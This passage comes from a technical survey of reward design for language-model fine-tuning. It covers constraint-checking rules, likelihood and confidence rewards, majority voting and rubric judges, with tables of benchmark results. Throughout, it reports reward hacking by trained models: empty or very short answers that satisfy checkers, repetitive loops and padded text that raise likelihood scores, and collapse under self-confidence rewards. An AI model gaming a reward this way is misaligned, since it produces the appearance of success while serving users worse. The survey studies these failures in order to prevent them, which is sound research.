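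A thin answer on IFBench therefore needn't come from rule-based training. This weakens one of Yoon and colleagues' starting observations, that frontier models with higher constraint satisfaction tend to have lower response quality. Those models differ in far more than their rewards. The controlled runs are better evidence because they compare the same model on the same constrained prompts before and after training.

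### The rule alone

The controlled runs used five settings: Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, each with and without written reasoning before the answer, and a version of Tülu 3 8B already trained with DPO. All runs used GRPO with eight answers per prompt and a light KL penalty. With the rule as the only reward, average constraint satisfaction rose from 26.98 to 44.93, but response quality fell in every setting, from an average of 4.51 to 2.96.

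Quality fell most on prompts where the model broke the constraints before training and met them afterwards. The average drop on these was 2.05 points, so many of the new successes were worse answers. But quality also fell by 1.26 points on prompts where the model met the constraints both before and after training. In one example, a user asks what a piece of code does and says no word may appear more than five times. The untuned model gave a short, correct explanation that already met the limit and scored 7 for quality. After training, the model answered only "config", which scored 1.

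Constraint satisfaction improved most on prompts with constraints on word use, which were the hardest for the untuned models, but answer quality also fell most on these prompts. The answers became much shorter too, since writing less is the easiest way to avoid repeating a word and the rule does not reward longer answers.

Publicly available models show a similar pattern. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI that go through imitation, DPO and then reinforcement learning. Yoon and colleagues compared three pairs of checkpoints from before and after the last stage. In all three, constraint satisfaction was higher after reinforcement learning and response quality was lower. The developers' own scores mostly agree, with AlpacaEval as the measure of general answers:

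| Model | IFBench, before → after | AlpacaEval, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Think 7B | 28.3 → 41.6 | 50.6 → 52.1 |
| Think 32B | 34.4 → 47.6 | 78.6 → 74.2 |
| Think 32B, longer training | 34.4 → 68.1 | 78.6 → 69.1 |
| Instruct 7B | 29.3 → 32.3 | 43.3 → 40.9 |
| Instruct 32B | 36.3 → 39.7 | 69.7 → 59.8 |

These pairs can't isolate the rule's effect, because the last stage also trained on mathematics, programming and general chat, with a judge scoring the chat. Instruct 32B lost almost ten points on AlpacaEval while gaining only 3.4 on IFBench, so something else in the mixture may be responsible for the loss. In a separate *Olmo 3* run that trained only on IFEval-style constraints, AlpacaEval scores still fell as IFEval scores rose.

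### What the rule leaves out

Yoon and colleagues use Bayes' rule to identify the missing part. Let $x$ be the request, $c$ the constraints and $y$ an answer. A good answer should be probable given both the request and the constraints, and that probability is proportional to a product of two factors:

$$p(y \mid x, c) \;\propto\; p(y \mid x) \times p(c \mid x, y)$$

The constant of proportionality is the same for every answer, so only these two factors matter when comparing answers. The factor $p(c \mid x, y)$ concerns whether the answer meets the constraints, and the rule's reward stands in for it. The factor $p(y \mid x)$ is how likely the answer would be if the request had no constraints, and the rule has no term for it. "Config" does perfectly on the first factor but very poorly on the second.

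The derivation is more of a motivation than a proof. The probability of an answer is a product over its tokens, so every extra token lowers it. Maximizing the formula as written would therefore favor very short answers, which is the problem it is supposed to fix. Yoon and colleagues instead use the starting model's mean log-likelihood per token, $\ell$, given only the bare request. The mean doesn't favor short answers, but a model can raise it by adding predictable text.

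The simplest way to restore the missing term is to add $0.1\,e^{\ell}$ to the reward of every answer that meets at least one constraint. The alternative that Yoon and colleagues propose, CALIF (Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following), rewards likelihood only within a range. Before training, the starting model writes one answer to the full prompt and one to the bare request. The likelihood of the first, $\ell_0$, is the lower bound, and the likelihood of the second, $\ell_1$, is the upper bound. If $v$ is the fraction of constraints that an answer meets, its reward is

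$$r = \begin{cases} v & \text{if } \ell < \ell_0 \\ v + \alpha & \text{if } \ell_0 \le \ell \le \ell_1 \text{ and } v > 0 \\ 0 & \text{if } \ell > \ell_1, \text{ or if } v = 0 \end{cases}$$

with $\alpha = 0.1$ in the main runs. An answer below the range looks less like a reply to the request than the model's old constrained answer did, so it gets no bonus. An answer above the range is more predictable than the model's natural reply to the bare request, which is suspicious enough to cost it the whole reward. In the less common case where $\ell_0$ is higher than $\ell_1$, no answer gets the bonus, but answers above $\ell_1$ still get zero.

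For the four invented answers about bridges, suppose the lower bound is −1.6 and the upper bound is −0.8. The short, informative answer has a likelihood of −1.4 and gets a reward of 1.1. The short, empty one gets 0 because its likelihood of −0.6 is above the range, and the two long answers get 0 because they break the word limit. Under GRPO, the informative answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others −0.58, whereas the rule alone treated the informative and empty answers alike. However, these bounds happen to separate the two short answers. If the empty answer had a likelihood of −1.0, it would also get 1.1.

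### Likelihood with and without limits

Yoon and colleagues compared all the versions on their smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B without written reasoning:

| Reward | Constraint satisfaction | Response quality | Mean log-likelihood | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 22.22 | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Rule alone | 41.44 | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| Rule plus direct likelihood bonus | 36.78 | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
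| CALIF | 28.78 | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |
| CALIF without the lower bound | 43.00 | 2.16 | −6.83 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper bound | 30.67 | 3.51 | −1.21 | 780 |

When the reward contained only the rule, answers shrank to less than a third of their former length and became very unlikely as replies to the bare request. The direct bonus reversed both changes, but quality fell even further. The answers became repetitive, which made them easy to predict. The share of distinct two-token sequences fell from 0.713 to 0.177, and the average length was so close to the 2,048-token limit that many answers were probably cut off. Likelihood was therefore a reasonable sign of quality under the rule alone, but not when training rewarded likelihood directly.

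The direct bonus had this effect even though it added only about 0.022 to the reward at the starting model's average likelihood and about 0.051 at the final level. Meeting one more constraint out of five added 0.2. The small bonus probably mattered because, when all eight answers meet the same number of constraints, it alone determines which to reinforce, and standard GRPO scales even a tiny difference up to a full-sized advantage. This would also explain why CALIF preserved quality at every $\alpha$ the team tried, from 0.001 to 1.

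Without the lower bound, the model wrote short, empty answers, much as it did under the rule alone. Without the upper bound, likelihood and length rose slowly while quality fell, a milder version of what happened with the direct bonus. The exact position of the bounds seems to matter less than having both. Quality stayed between 4.00 and 4.04 when Yoon and colleagues estimated the bounds from eight sampled answers each and when they tried a narrower and a wider range.

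Across the five settings, CALIF raised constraint satisfaction from 26.98 to 34.64, which is 43% of the gain from the rule alone. Quality was 4.51 before training and 4.59 after, so some of the gain is possible without worse answers. The experiment doesn't show whether the rest of the gain requires worse answers. CALIF may instead be too cautious, because it gives no reward to a compliant answer that happens to be more likely than a single sampled reply.

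Making the KL penalty heavy enough to fully preserve Qwen3-1.7B's quality left almost no gain in constraint satisfaction, whereas CALIF raised it by 6.56 points. A plausible reason is that the KL penalty compares the model with its old behavior on the full prompt, including the constraints, and so pulls it back toward its old answers, most of which broke those constraints. CALIF measures an answer's likelihood given only the request without its constraints, so the answer can change considerably and still receive the bonus.

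All the quality scores come from a language model that scores one answer at a time, which can hide moderate losses. In a test by Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, the measured drop in quality was 3.5% when a judge model scored answers singly, but 23% when the same judge compared the restricted and unrestricted answers side by side. Yoon and colleagues compared CALIF with the rule alone side by side, and CALIF's answer won 1,065 of 1,500 comparisons and lost 222. The harm from the rule alone is too large to be an artifact of the scoring method. But the paper reports no side-by-side comparison between CALIF and the untuned models, so the evidence that CALIF preserves quality is weaker than the evidence that the rule alone damages it.

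### Adding a judge instead

In the judge runs, a language model's rating replaced likelihood as the source of the bonus. One version used the untuned policy as the judge, and the other used a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. Yoon and colleagues ran these in two of the five settings:

| Source of the bonus | Tülu 3 8B: constraints | Tülu 3 8B: quality | Qwen3-4B with reasoning: constraints | Qwen3-4B with reasoning: quality |
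|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood range (CALIF) | 29.78 | 5.23 | 43.33 | 4.95 |
| Untuned policy as judge | 28.11 | 4.64 | 39.33 | 5.23 |
| Larger judge | 26.89 | 5.43 | 41.00 | 5.32 |

Training with the larger judge produced the highest quality in both settings, and training with CALIF produced the highest constraint satisfaction. The judges had an advantage on quality because they used the same rating prompt as the evaluation, so the policy was trained on the criteria it was later tested on. The result isn't circular, because a different model did the final scoring.

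Three further benchmarks, described in the next subsection, bring the number of measures to eleven. CALIF beat both judges on ten of them for Tülu and seven for Qwen, sometimes by very little (3.30 against 3.29 in one case). On FollowBench, one of the three added benchmarks, 65.27% of Tülu's answers met every constraint before training. Training with the larger judge lowered that share to 63.26%, and training with the policy as its own judge lowered it to 60.28%, so both left the model worse at following this wider range of instructions. Training with CALIF raised the share to 67.88%.

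This is a limited test of what judges can do, because each score counted only as above or below the judge's average over all the training prompts. All eight answers to an easy request may score above that average, and all eight answers to a hard one may score below it. In either case the judge's scores have no effect on the update. A graded score could preserve much more of the information. Likelihood and judge ratings were also always added to the rule, so the experiments show what each contributes alongside a checker, not what a model would learn from either one alone.

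### Requirements the rule never checked

The three additional benchmarks cover both requirements that a program can check and requirements that need judgment. AdvancedIF uses criteria that experts wrote for each request, FollowBench adds constraints one level at a time, and ComplexBench scores different kinds of requirement separately. Together they provide nine measures for each of the five settings, which makes 45 comparisons with the untuned models. The rule alone improved the score in 14 of these comparisons, and CALIF improved it in 40.

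The 45 comparisons aren't independent, because several are different summaries of the same answers. The 14 improvements are also unevenly spread. Qwen3-4B with written reasoning accounts for six of them, while Qwen3-1.7B without it improved on none. Averages over the five settings on ComplexBench show more clearly what changed:

| Kind of requirement | Before training | Rule alone | CALIF |
|---|---|---|---|
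| Format and length | 53.4 | 56.0 | 54.4 |
| Word use | 61.3 | 57.1 | 63.3 |
| Meaning | 61.1 | 57.2 | 63.9 |
| Usefulness and factual accuracy | 57.7 | 51.4 | 57.6 |

Under the rule alone, only the average for format and length rose, and that category is closest to what the training constraints checked. Scores for word use fell even though the constraints included required keywords, and usefulness fell in all five settings. This fits the view that a model improves at what its reward measures, but the improvement was narrower than "instruction following" implies. CALIF did better on word use and meaning but left usefulness unchanged. Its 40 improvements mostly reflect better adherence to instructions rather than better substance in the answers.

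### How far the trained skill carries over

Pyatkin and colleagues found that training on one set of constraints also helped with constraints of other types, so the models learned more than how to pass particular checks, despite their empty answers. The rule-trained Tülu 3 8B rose from 81.1 to 92.2 on IFEval, whose constraint types were in the training data, and from 25.5 to 44.6 on IFBench, whose types were not. Its AlpacaEval score fell from 33.5 to 21.3, while its scores in mathematics and general knowledge fell by only one or two points.

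The carry-over depends on variety in the training data. In one experiment, models trained on the same constraint types as the test but with different numbers, such as limits of 20 to 40 sentences instead of 1 to 20, did worse than models trained on the test's range. A range that included the test's numbers and extended beyond them worked at least as well as the exact range. Training with up to five or six constraints per prompt also helped, although prompts in the two benchmarks contain at most three. Removing the length or keyword category from training hurt IFEval scores most, while removing changes of case or format made little difference.

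Some of the gain on new constraints may not be a gain in skill. The largest improvement on IFBench, from 7.0 to 48.1, was in the word constraints category, where Yoon and colleagues saw the sharpest loss of quality and the most shortening. A model that has learned to write very little will meet many limits that weren't in its training. Writing less doesn't help it include a minimum number of names or pronouns, so brevity can't explain the whole gain, but the constraint score alone doesn't show how much comes from brevity and how much from skill.

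Pyatkin and colleagues also compared GRPO with DPO on the same prompts and checks. For DPO, they sampled answers from five other models and paired an answer that met every constraint with one that did not.

| Starting model and test | Before | After DPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation-stage Tülu 3, IFEval | 72.8 | 76.9 | 85.8 |
| Imitation-stage Tülu 3, IFBench | 20.7 | 25.2 | 28.6 |
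| DPO-stage Tülu 3, IFEval | 81.1 | 79.7 | 89.7 |
| DPO-stage Tülu 3, IFBench | 25.5 | 29.3 | 30.6 |

GRPO scored higher in every comparison, but most of its lead was on familiar types of constraint. When training started from the DPO-stage model, GRPO led by ten points on IFEval but only 1.3 on IFBench. How much a model learns from the same rule can therefore depend on the training procedure. GRPO does even better with more suitable data, as the final recipe's score of 44.6 shows.

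To limit the damage to general answers, they added a reward model. Answers that met the constraints gained a point if the reward model scored them above a threshold and lost half a point if it did not. The AlpacaEval score recovered to 31.6, but the IFBench score was only 30, a loss of about three quarters of the gain over the starting model. CALIF produced a similar trade-off without the added reward model. *IFDECORATOR* (2025) reports that checking whether the answer serves the intent of the request also reduces reward hacking.

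Pyatkin and colleagues obtained some of their best IFBench scores by training pretrained models directly, with written reasoning and no imitation stage. Qwen2.5-7B reached 53.7 this way, compared with 45.9 for the version that had already learned to answer requests. But the directly trained model scored 1.1 on AlpacaEval and solved only 15.3% of the problems on GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Precision over Diversity*, present the mathematics score as a loss of 76.8 points. This is misleading because they compare it with the score of the instruction-tuned Qwen model, while this training started from the pretrained one. Scores on IFBench have risen quickly. Leading models such as GPT-4.1 scored below 50 when the benchmark appeared in July 2025, and Zeng and colleagues list Gemini 3.0 Pro at 68.7.

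Their own experiments tested whether rule-based training carries over to constraints that no program can check, such as a polite tone. They trained each of four models in three ways: on prompts with only hard constraints, checked by code; on prompts with only soft constraints, checked by a language model; and on a mixture. The soft-only runs are the closest to using a judge as the only source of reward, although this judge assessed whether answers met the constraints, not how good they were. Averaged over five instruction-following benchmarks, the hard-only run beat the soft-only run for every model, by 0.8 to 2.7 points. On CFBench, which includes soft constraints, it was ahead for three models and tied for the fourth. The soft-only model earned about 4% more reward during training than the hard-only model but scored about 2% lower in tests, probably because its judge detected only a fifth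 of the answers that broke a soft constraint.

Zeng and colleagues conclude that a precise reward matters more than a varied one, and that hard constraints alone consistently beat a mixture. Their results support the first claim better than the second, since the mixture had the higher average for two of the four models.

Peng and colleagues had found that scoring only the hard constraints lowered their model's result on CFBench, but in the newer study, by Zeng and colleagues, hard-only training raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 44.0 to 49.0. Both teams drew on the same collection of instructions. Zeng and colleagues describe their hard-only data as containing no soft constraints. Peng and colleagues left the soft constraints in the prompts but stopped scoring them, so their model trained on thousands of requests in which most of the instructions had no effect on the reward, and it may have learned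 to ignore those instructions. This is only a likely explanation, because the starting models also differed, but it would be easy to test by training one model on the same prompts with and without the unscored constraints.

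## When rewarding likelihood produces repetition

Rewarding the log-probability of a reference answer worked well on mathematics, but the direct likelihood bonus in Yoon and colleagues' experiments made answers repetitive. The model can't change a reference answer, so repetition in its reasoning raises the first reward only if it makes that answer more likely, for example when the model keeps restating a correct result. The likelihood bonus scores the model's own output, so the model can raise it by repeating itself, since repetitive text is among the easiest to predict.

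### How a loop raises the average

Suppose a model writes 20 tokens of an ordinary answer, each with a log-probability of −1.5. It then falls into a loop in which each token has a log-probability of −0.05, which is a probability of about 95%.

| Loop tokens after the first 20 | Total log-probability | Mean per token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −30 | −1.5 |
| 20 | −31 | −0.775 |
| 80 | −34 | −0.34 |
| 180 | −39 | −0.195 |
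| 480 | −54 | −0.108 |

When an answer falls into a repetitive loop, every added token raises its mean likelihood, although the loop adds no content. If one answer in a GRPO group contains a loop, it gets a high advantage, and the update makes all its tokens more probable, including those that started the loop. The next batch then contains more loops. Once every answer loops, the longest loops still score highest, so training keeps favoring longer loops until the answers reach the length limit.

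Tokens in a loop are so predictable because language models tend to copy from recent text. In *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production*, Wang, Zou and Min (2025) report that each time a phrase appears, it becomes more probable, and that this effect is strongest for phrases that were likely to begin with. They encountered it in a system that explains banking software, where the model sometimes repeated a method name or the keyword "endif" until it reached its token limit. Holtzman and colleagues had already attributed such loops to always choosing highly probable text in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019).

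A likelihood reward can therefore increase repetition just by making a model's existing habit of looping more frequent. This fits a finding in *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which tracked the internal activity associated with repetition during fine-tuning. Reward optimization mostly preserved that pattern of activity and changed how often the model produced it, whereas supervised fine-tuning altered the pattern itself.

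A light KL penalty is too weak to prevent this. Suppose the reward is the mean log-likelihood under the starting model. The formula for the ideally tuned model then gives the log-odds of the 200-token loop against the 20-token answer as

$$-9 + \frac{1.305}{\beta}$$

where −9 is the difference in total log-probability and 1.305 is the difference in reward. The loop becomes the more probable of the two when $\beta$ is below about 0.145. At 0.04, the weight in *DeepSeekMath*, it is about 18 billion times as probable. Real training stops far short of the ideal solution, but the penalty would still be pulling much more weakly than the reward.

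Rewarding the total log-probability instead of the mean removes the incentive to loop but creates an incentive to write as little as possible. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) tried both in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*. When they rewarded Qwen2.5-3B for the total, its answers quickly became much shorter and its accuracy fell sharply. When they rewarded Qwen2.5-1.5B for the mean, its answers became too long and training became unstable.

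### Rewards for confidence

Zhao and colleagues' own method, Intuitor, rewards self-certainty, which measures how far the model's next-token probabilities are from uniform. With $V$ the vocabulary, $|V|$ its size and $p_t(v)$ the probability of token $v$ at position $t$, the score is

$$\text{self-certainty} = -\frac{1}{T\,|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v \in V} \log\big(|V|\,p_t(v)\big)$$

A related reward is negative entropy, the average over positions of $\sum_v p_t(v)\log p_t(v)$. Entropy weights each token's log-probability by its probability, while self-certainty weights all tokens equally and so depends heavily on how little probability the model gives to unlikely tokens. For example, with a vocabulary of four tokens, probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give a self-certainty of 2.08, while 0.5, 0.498, 0.001 and 0.001 give 2.42. The second distribution is split almost evenly between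 two tokens and has about four times the entropy, yet its self-certainty is higher. The two rewards can therefore favor different text, even though both are measures of confidence.

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on the 7,500 MATH training problems. They compared rewarding self-certainty with rewarding a match to the correct answer or to the most common answer in the group. CRUXEval-O asks a model to predict a program's output.

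| Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| Correct answer | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| Most common answer | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

Self-certainty, which uses no known answers, came close to the correct-answer reward on mathematics and beat it on both programming tests. It even reduced repetition in Qwen2.5-1.5B, which at first answered many prompts with repetitive nonsense. After training, the model wrote coherent solutions, and its GSM8K score rose from 0.2% to 71.1%.

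With the entropy reward, the same small model instead wrote a single character over and over after a few updates, whatever the prompt. Qwen2.5-3B reached about the same peak accuracy with the entropy reward as with self-certainty, but its accuracy then declined steadily and its answers grew longer. This suggests that an entropy reward is most dangerous when the starting model already repeats itself often.

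Others had more success with entropy. *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) credits Agarwal and colleagues (2025) with first studying entropy minimization in language-model fine-tuning, and Zhao and colleagues cite that work as evidence that the reward can improve reasoning without labels. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) reports gains on mathematics and science tests across several families of instruction-tuned models. Confidence in the last few tokens of a response correlated best with accuracy, so a reward averaged over the whole response may mostly score tokens whose confidence is a poor guide to correctness.

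A policy can also write predictable text without looping. In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues computed self-certainty with a frozen copy of the starting model. After about 100 steps, the policy began to append an unrelated, already solved problem to its answers, which raised the score while accuracy collapsed. This didn't happen when they computed self-certainty with the policy itself as it trained. They concluded that updating the scorer prevents exploitation, but longer runs by other teams contradict that conclusion.

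### Early gains, then decline

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, trained several models on the same MATH problems with self-certainty, negative entropy or mean log-likelihood, always computed by the current policy. These are the self-certainty results for the base (pretrained) and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-3B:

| Training step | Base, MATH-500 | Base, GSM8K | Instruct, MATH-500 | Instruct, GSM8K |
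|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.4% | 64.9% | 63.6% | 86.0% |
| 20 | 58.3% | 77.8% | 62.1% | 82.1% |
| 40 | 52.6% | 75.6% | 59.1% | 80.2% |
| 60 | 49.6% | 70.1% | 53.4% | 75.0% |
| 80 | 45.4% | 67.0% | 49.6% | 74.5% |

The base model improved for about 20 steps and then declined, while the instruction-tuned model declined from the start. The early gain came from formatting. Between steps 0 and 20, the number of MATH-500 responses in the wrong format fell from 67 to 3, but the number with a correct answer in any format went from 291 to 289. By step 40 it was down to 261, so the model had become worse at mathematics. (The paper's text gives 235, which is the number of wrong answers.)

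Zhang and colleagues explain the decline as a shift from too little confidence to too much. In some of their examples, the untuned Qwen3-1.7B reaches a correct answer and then rechecks it until it runs out of tokens. Words such as "wait", "but" and "check" appear where the model is uncertain, so a confidence reward makes them rarer. At first this lets the model finish, but later the model stops catching its mistakes. In one example, it solves a polynomial division correctly at training step 40 but later gives the remainder as −5x + 3 instead of −13x + 3.

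In the worst runs, responses suddenly became much shorter instead of looping. Rewarding mean log-likelihood caused this in the base Qwen2.5-3B within 20 steps. A short stock phrase can have as high a mean log-likelihood as a long loop, so which one a model produces may depend on what it already tends to write. On Qwen3-1.7B, the same reward raised the MATH-500 score from 58.7% to 70.4% over 60 steps before the score started to fall.

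Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference between base and instruction-tuned models to the lower entropy of instruction-tuned models. They averaged the weights of the two versions in different proportions and found that mixtures with higher initial entropy generally improved more. However, averaging also changes how well a model follows the required format, and an instruction-tuned model has fewer formatting errors to correct, which could also explain the result. The difference also isn't universal. Intuitor raised Llama3.2-3B-Instruct from 43.6% to 47.6% on mathematics, and *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* found gains in many instruction-tuned models.

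The early gains may not require high confidence. In the experiments with a single training problem, an entropy bonus alone, which makes a model less confident, produced most of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's gain on MATH-500. Rewarding confidence also improved that model in Zhang and colleagues' tests, from 53.2% to as much as 70.0%. The model is unlikely to have learned the same mathematics from opposite training signals, so both may have mainly helped it finish its answers properly.

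In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B with Intuitor in a longer run. Between steps 30 and 80, the model's confidence, measured as average self-certainty, rose from 55.03 to 61.54 while its validation accuracy fell from 73.43% to zero. In one late response, the model listed and rechecked the divisors of 284 many times but left out 142, even though it had earlier computed 284/2 = 142. Its self-certainty on this problem had risen from 93.74 at the best checkpoint to 101.60.

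Short training runs probably don't explain why Zhao and colleagues saw no such collapse. Their main runs lasted one pass through the data, or about 58 steps, but Zhang and colleagues trained the same base model with the same KL weight and nearly the same group size, and its MATH-500 score was below its starting value by step 60. The two teams used different training software, and their settings may have differed in other ways. Zhao and colleagues also had to simplify the prompt, lower the learning rate and sample more answers to train larger models stably.

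### Rewards for agreement

Majority voting gives a reward of 1 to each sampled answer that matches the group's most common answer, and 0 to the rest. The reward doesn't depend on how predictable the text is, so a repetitive response earns nothing unless it still ends in the most common answer. In Lu and colleagues' comparison, majority voting raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average over 12 mathematics and science benchmarks from 24.0% to 35.6%, compared with 34.5% for self-certainty and 36.1% for rewarding correct answers. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, it raised the average from 24.7% to 27.1%, while self-certainty reached 24.9%. These scores come from the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy in each run, so they don't show what happened after that checkpoint.

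This reward scores a wrong answer as highly as a correct one if the model gives it consistently. A policy that answered "1" to every problem would receive the full reward. Every group would then have identical scores and zero advantages, so the reward wouldn't correct the error. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat et al., 2025) analyzes this kind of reward hacking. The policy's own mistakes can become its next labels here, unlike in *Spurious Rewards*, where the untuned model produced the majority answers in advance and the policy couldn't change them.

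He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, tested rewards for confidence and rewards for agreement. Accuracy rose and then fell with all of them. They argue that every such reward sharpens the model's initial preferences. In their experiments, the timing of the collapse depended more on the starting model than on the details of the method.

### Stopping early and limiting confidence

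Early stopping keeps the initial gains, but the trainer can't tell when to stop from the reward, because it keeps rising. A small set of problems with known answers would show when to stop, although using one gives up some of the advantage of training without labels. He et al. found that training on a small dataset avoided collapse even when all the model's initial preferences were wrong. They suggest using these rewards to briefly adapt a model to a specific set of questions.

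An upper bound like CALIF's removes the incentive to become ever more predictable. Lu and colleagues tried a single cutoff for all prompts instead of a bound for each one, excluding responses with a self-certainty above 56. Final accuracy rose only from 62.7% to 64.3%, and peak accuracy fell from 69.7% to 68.9%.

In the same comparison, their own method, Selective Internal Feedback (SIF), worked better, with accuracy that peaked at 73.4% and ended at 72.7%. SIF ranks each response's tokens by certainty and compares ten sections of the ranking with the same sections of the other responses' rankings. To earn a reward, a response must win at least eight of these ten comparisons against at least three quarters of the other responses. SIF also excludes responses under 550 tokens and groups in which all the rewards are equal.

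This prevents a few extremely confident tokens from deciding the reward, but it doesn't rule out loops. In a response with the same proportions as the 200-token example, nine of the ten sections would contain only loop tokens, and the response could still win. Lu and colleagues tested SIF on three models with at most about 3 billion parameters, so it may not remain stable in larger models or on open-ended writing.

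### Penalizing and rejecting loops

Adding a repetition penalty to the reward is the most direct approach, but there is little evidence of its effect on its own. The unreleased run of Gnani.AI's Evon model included one, but it also included several other changes. A penalty for repeated phrases would catch a copied sentence, but it could miss a policy that pads its answers with solved problems or keeps rechecking the same calculation in new words.

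Wang, Zou and Min tested a penalty that lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared, applied while the model generates text rather than during training. In one test it reduced loops in descriptions of business rules from 9 of 30 cases to none, but it didn't fix the loops in lists of method calls or diagram code. This may be because correct answers in those formats must also reuse many of the same tokens.

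They had more general success with DPO. In each training pair, the chosen answer was correct and the rejected one repeated part of its text 2, 4, 8 or 16 times. After training, the share of outputs with loops fell from 60% to 2% for method calls and from 45% to 0% for diagrams. The test sets had only 25 and 28 cases, and a single pass over 25 cases can't produce a rate of 2%, so these figures are better evidence of a large reduction than of precise rates.

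Preference pairs can reduce loops without explicitly targeting them. In *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"*, Qian (2026) used a language model to judge pairs of short Chinese essays from a 0.6-billion-parameter model. The judge saw each pair in both orders, and Qian kept only the pairs where it chose the same essay both times. After DPO on 89 of these pairs, a measure of repeated ten-token sequences fell from 0.114 to 0.000. In blind comparisons on new prompts, the judge preferred the tuned model 83.3% of the time, counting ties as half.

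Some of the reduction may come from shorter essays, which have less room for loops. The median length fell from 237 characters to 151, although the requested length was about 300. With 240 pairs, it fell to 75. The judge chose the shorter essay in 68% of the consistent pairs, and the model learned that preference through DPO.

Qian repaired much of this by adding an imitation term to the DPO loss:

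$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - w\,\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{T_c}$$

where $T_c$ is the length of the chosen essay $y_c$. With $w = 0.1$, repetition stayed near zero at 0.003 and the judge preferred the tuned model 77.1% of the time. The median length recovered to 156 characters according to the paper's table, or 213 according to its text. A weight of 0.3 also lengthened the essays but removed the improvement in style.

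The added term is a mean log-likelihood, the same quantity that can cause loops when used as a reward. It didn't cause them here because the chosen essays were fixed, even though the model had written them itself before training. The risk of loops depends on whether the policy can change the text while it is being scored.

Qian tested only one small model on one kind of essay, with one judge and eight held-out prompts. The same judge labelled the training pairs and made the final comparisons, and Qian hasn't established how well its preferences match human readers'.

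## What judge rewards improve besides length and style

A judge reward can score a piece of medical advice or a short story, which no program can check. The judge's preferences then become part of what the model learns. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes a judge's score as a sum,

$$J(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + B(y) + \varepsilon$$

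where $r_{\text{true}}$ is how well answer $y$ really serves request $x$, $B$ stands for the judge's biases, such as a preference for long answers, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Training can raise the score through either of the first two terms, and finding out which takes a second measurement, such as a test with checkable answers or a comparison by people. Evon's judge training passed the first kind of test in programming and science, even though it damaged short answers and translation.

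### Judging against a list of criteria

Gains on open-ended tasks are the main argument for judge rewards. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave the judge a rubric for each question, which listed weighted criteria. A language model wrote each rubric from a reference answer. For a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis, the essential criteria were the right formula and a recommendation of about 150 milliequivalents in the first four hours. Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 20,000 medical questions and, separately, about 20,000 science questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

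Compared with training on a judge that rated each answer from 1 to 10, training on the best rubric reward raised scores by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with grading criteria from physicians, and by up to 7% on GPQA Diamond. Both figures are relative gains, not percentage points. The GPQA Diamond gain is better evidence that the answers improved in substance, because the test is multiple-choice and a longer or more polished answer earns no extra credit. On HealthBench, GPT-4o-mini was both the training judge and the grader.

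In a further experiment, they trained on 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others:

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's rating alone | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric from a model that saw no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric from a model that saw a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric from physicians | 34.8% |

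Giving the judge either a reference answer or a rubric improved results by about eight points over a rating made with neither. A rubric based on a reference answer improved them by twelve, slightly more than the physicians' own rubrics did. In the main runs, a separate rubric for each question worked better than one generic list for all of them.

Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, applied a similar idea to everyday requests. For each of 130,000 requests, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct read several answers of varying quality and wrote a checklist of the ways an answer could fail. The same model then scored two of the policy's answers on every item, and a program also checked the items it could. DPO trained the policy to prefer the answer with the higher total.

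Scoring each item on a checklist can catch failures that a single rating misses. In one example, a user wanted a greeting translated into Spanish. Without a checklist, the judge gave 100 points to both a correct translation and garbled text. When it scored the checklist items, it gave the correct translation 95.2 and the garbled text 0.

### Better at instructions or better at chat

With DPO, researchers can change the scorer that labels the preference pairs and leave the rest of the training nearly unchanged. Viswanathan and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, although each scorer also determined which 40% of the pairs to keep. InFoBench, IFEval and FollowBench test whether answers meet stated requirements. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval use a language model to compare answers to ordinary requests with another model's answers. The Arena-Hard scores below are corrected for style, and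 the AlpacaEval scores are corrected for length.

| Source of preferences | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 42.8 | 36.2 |
| Skywork reward model | 76.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 50.3 | 41.5 |
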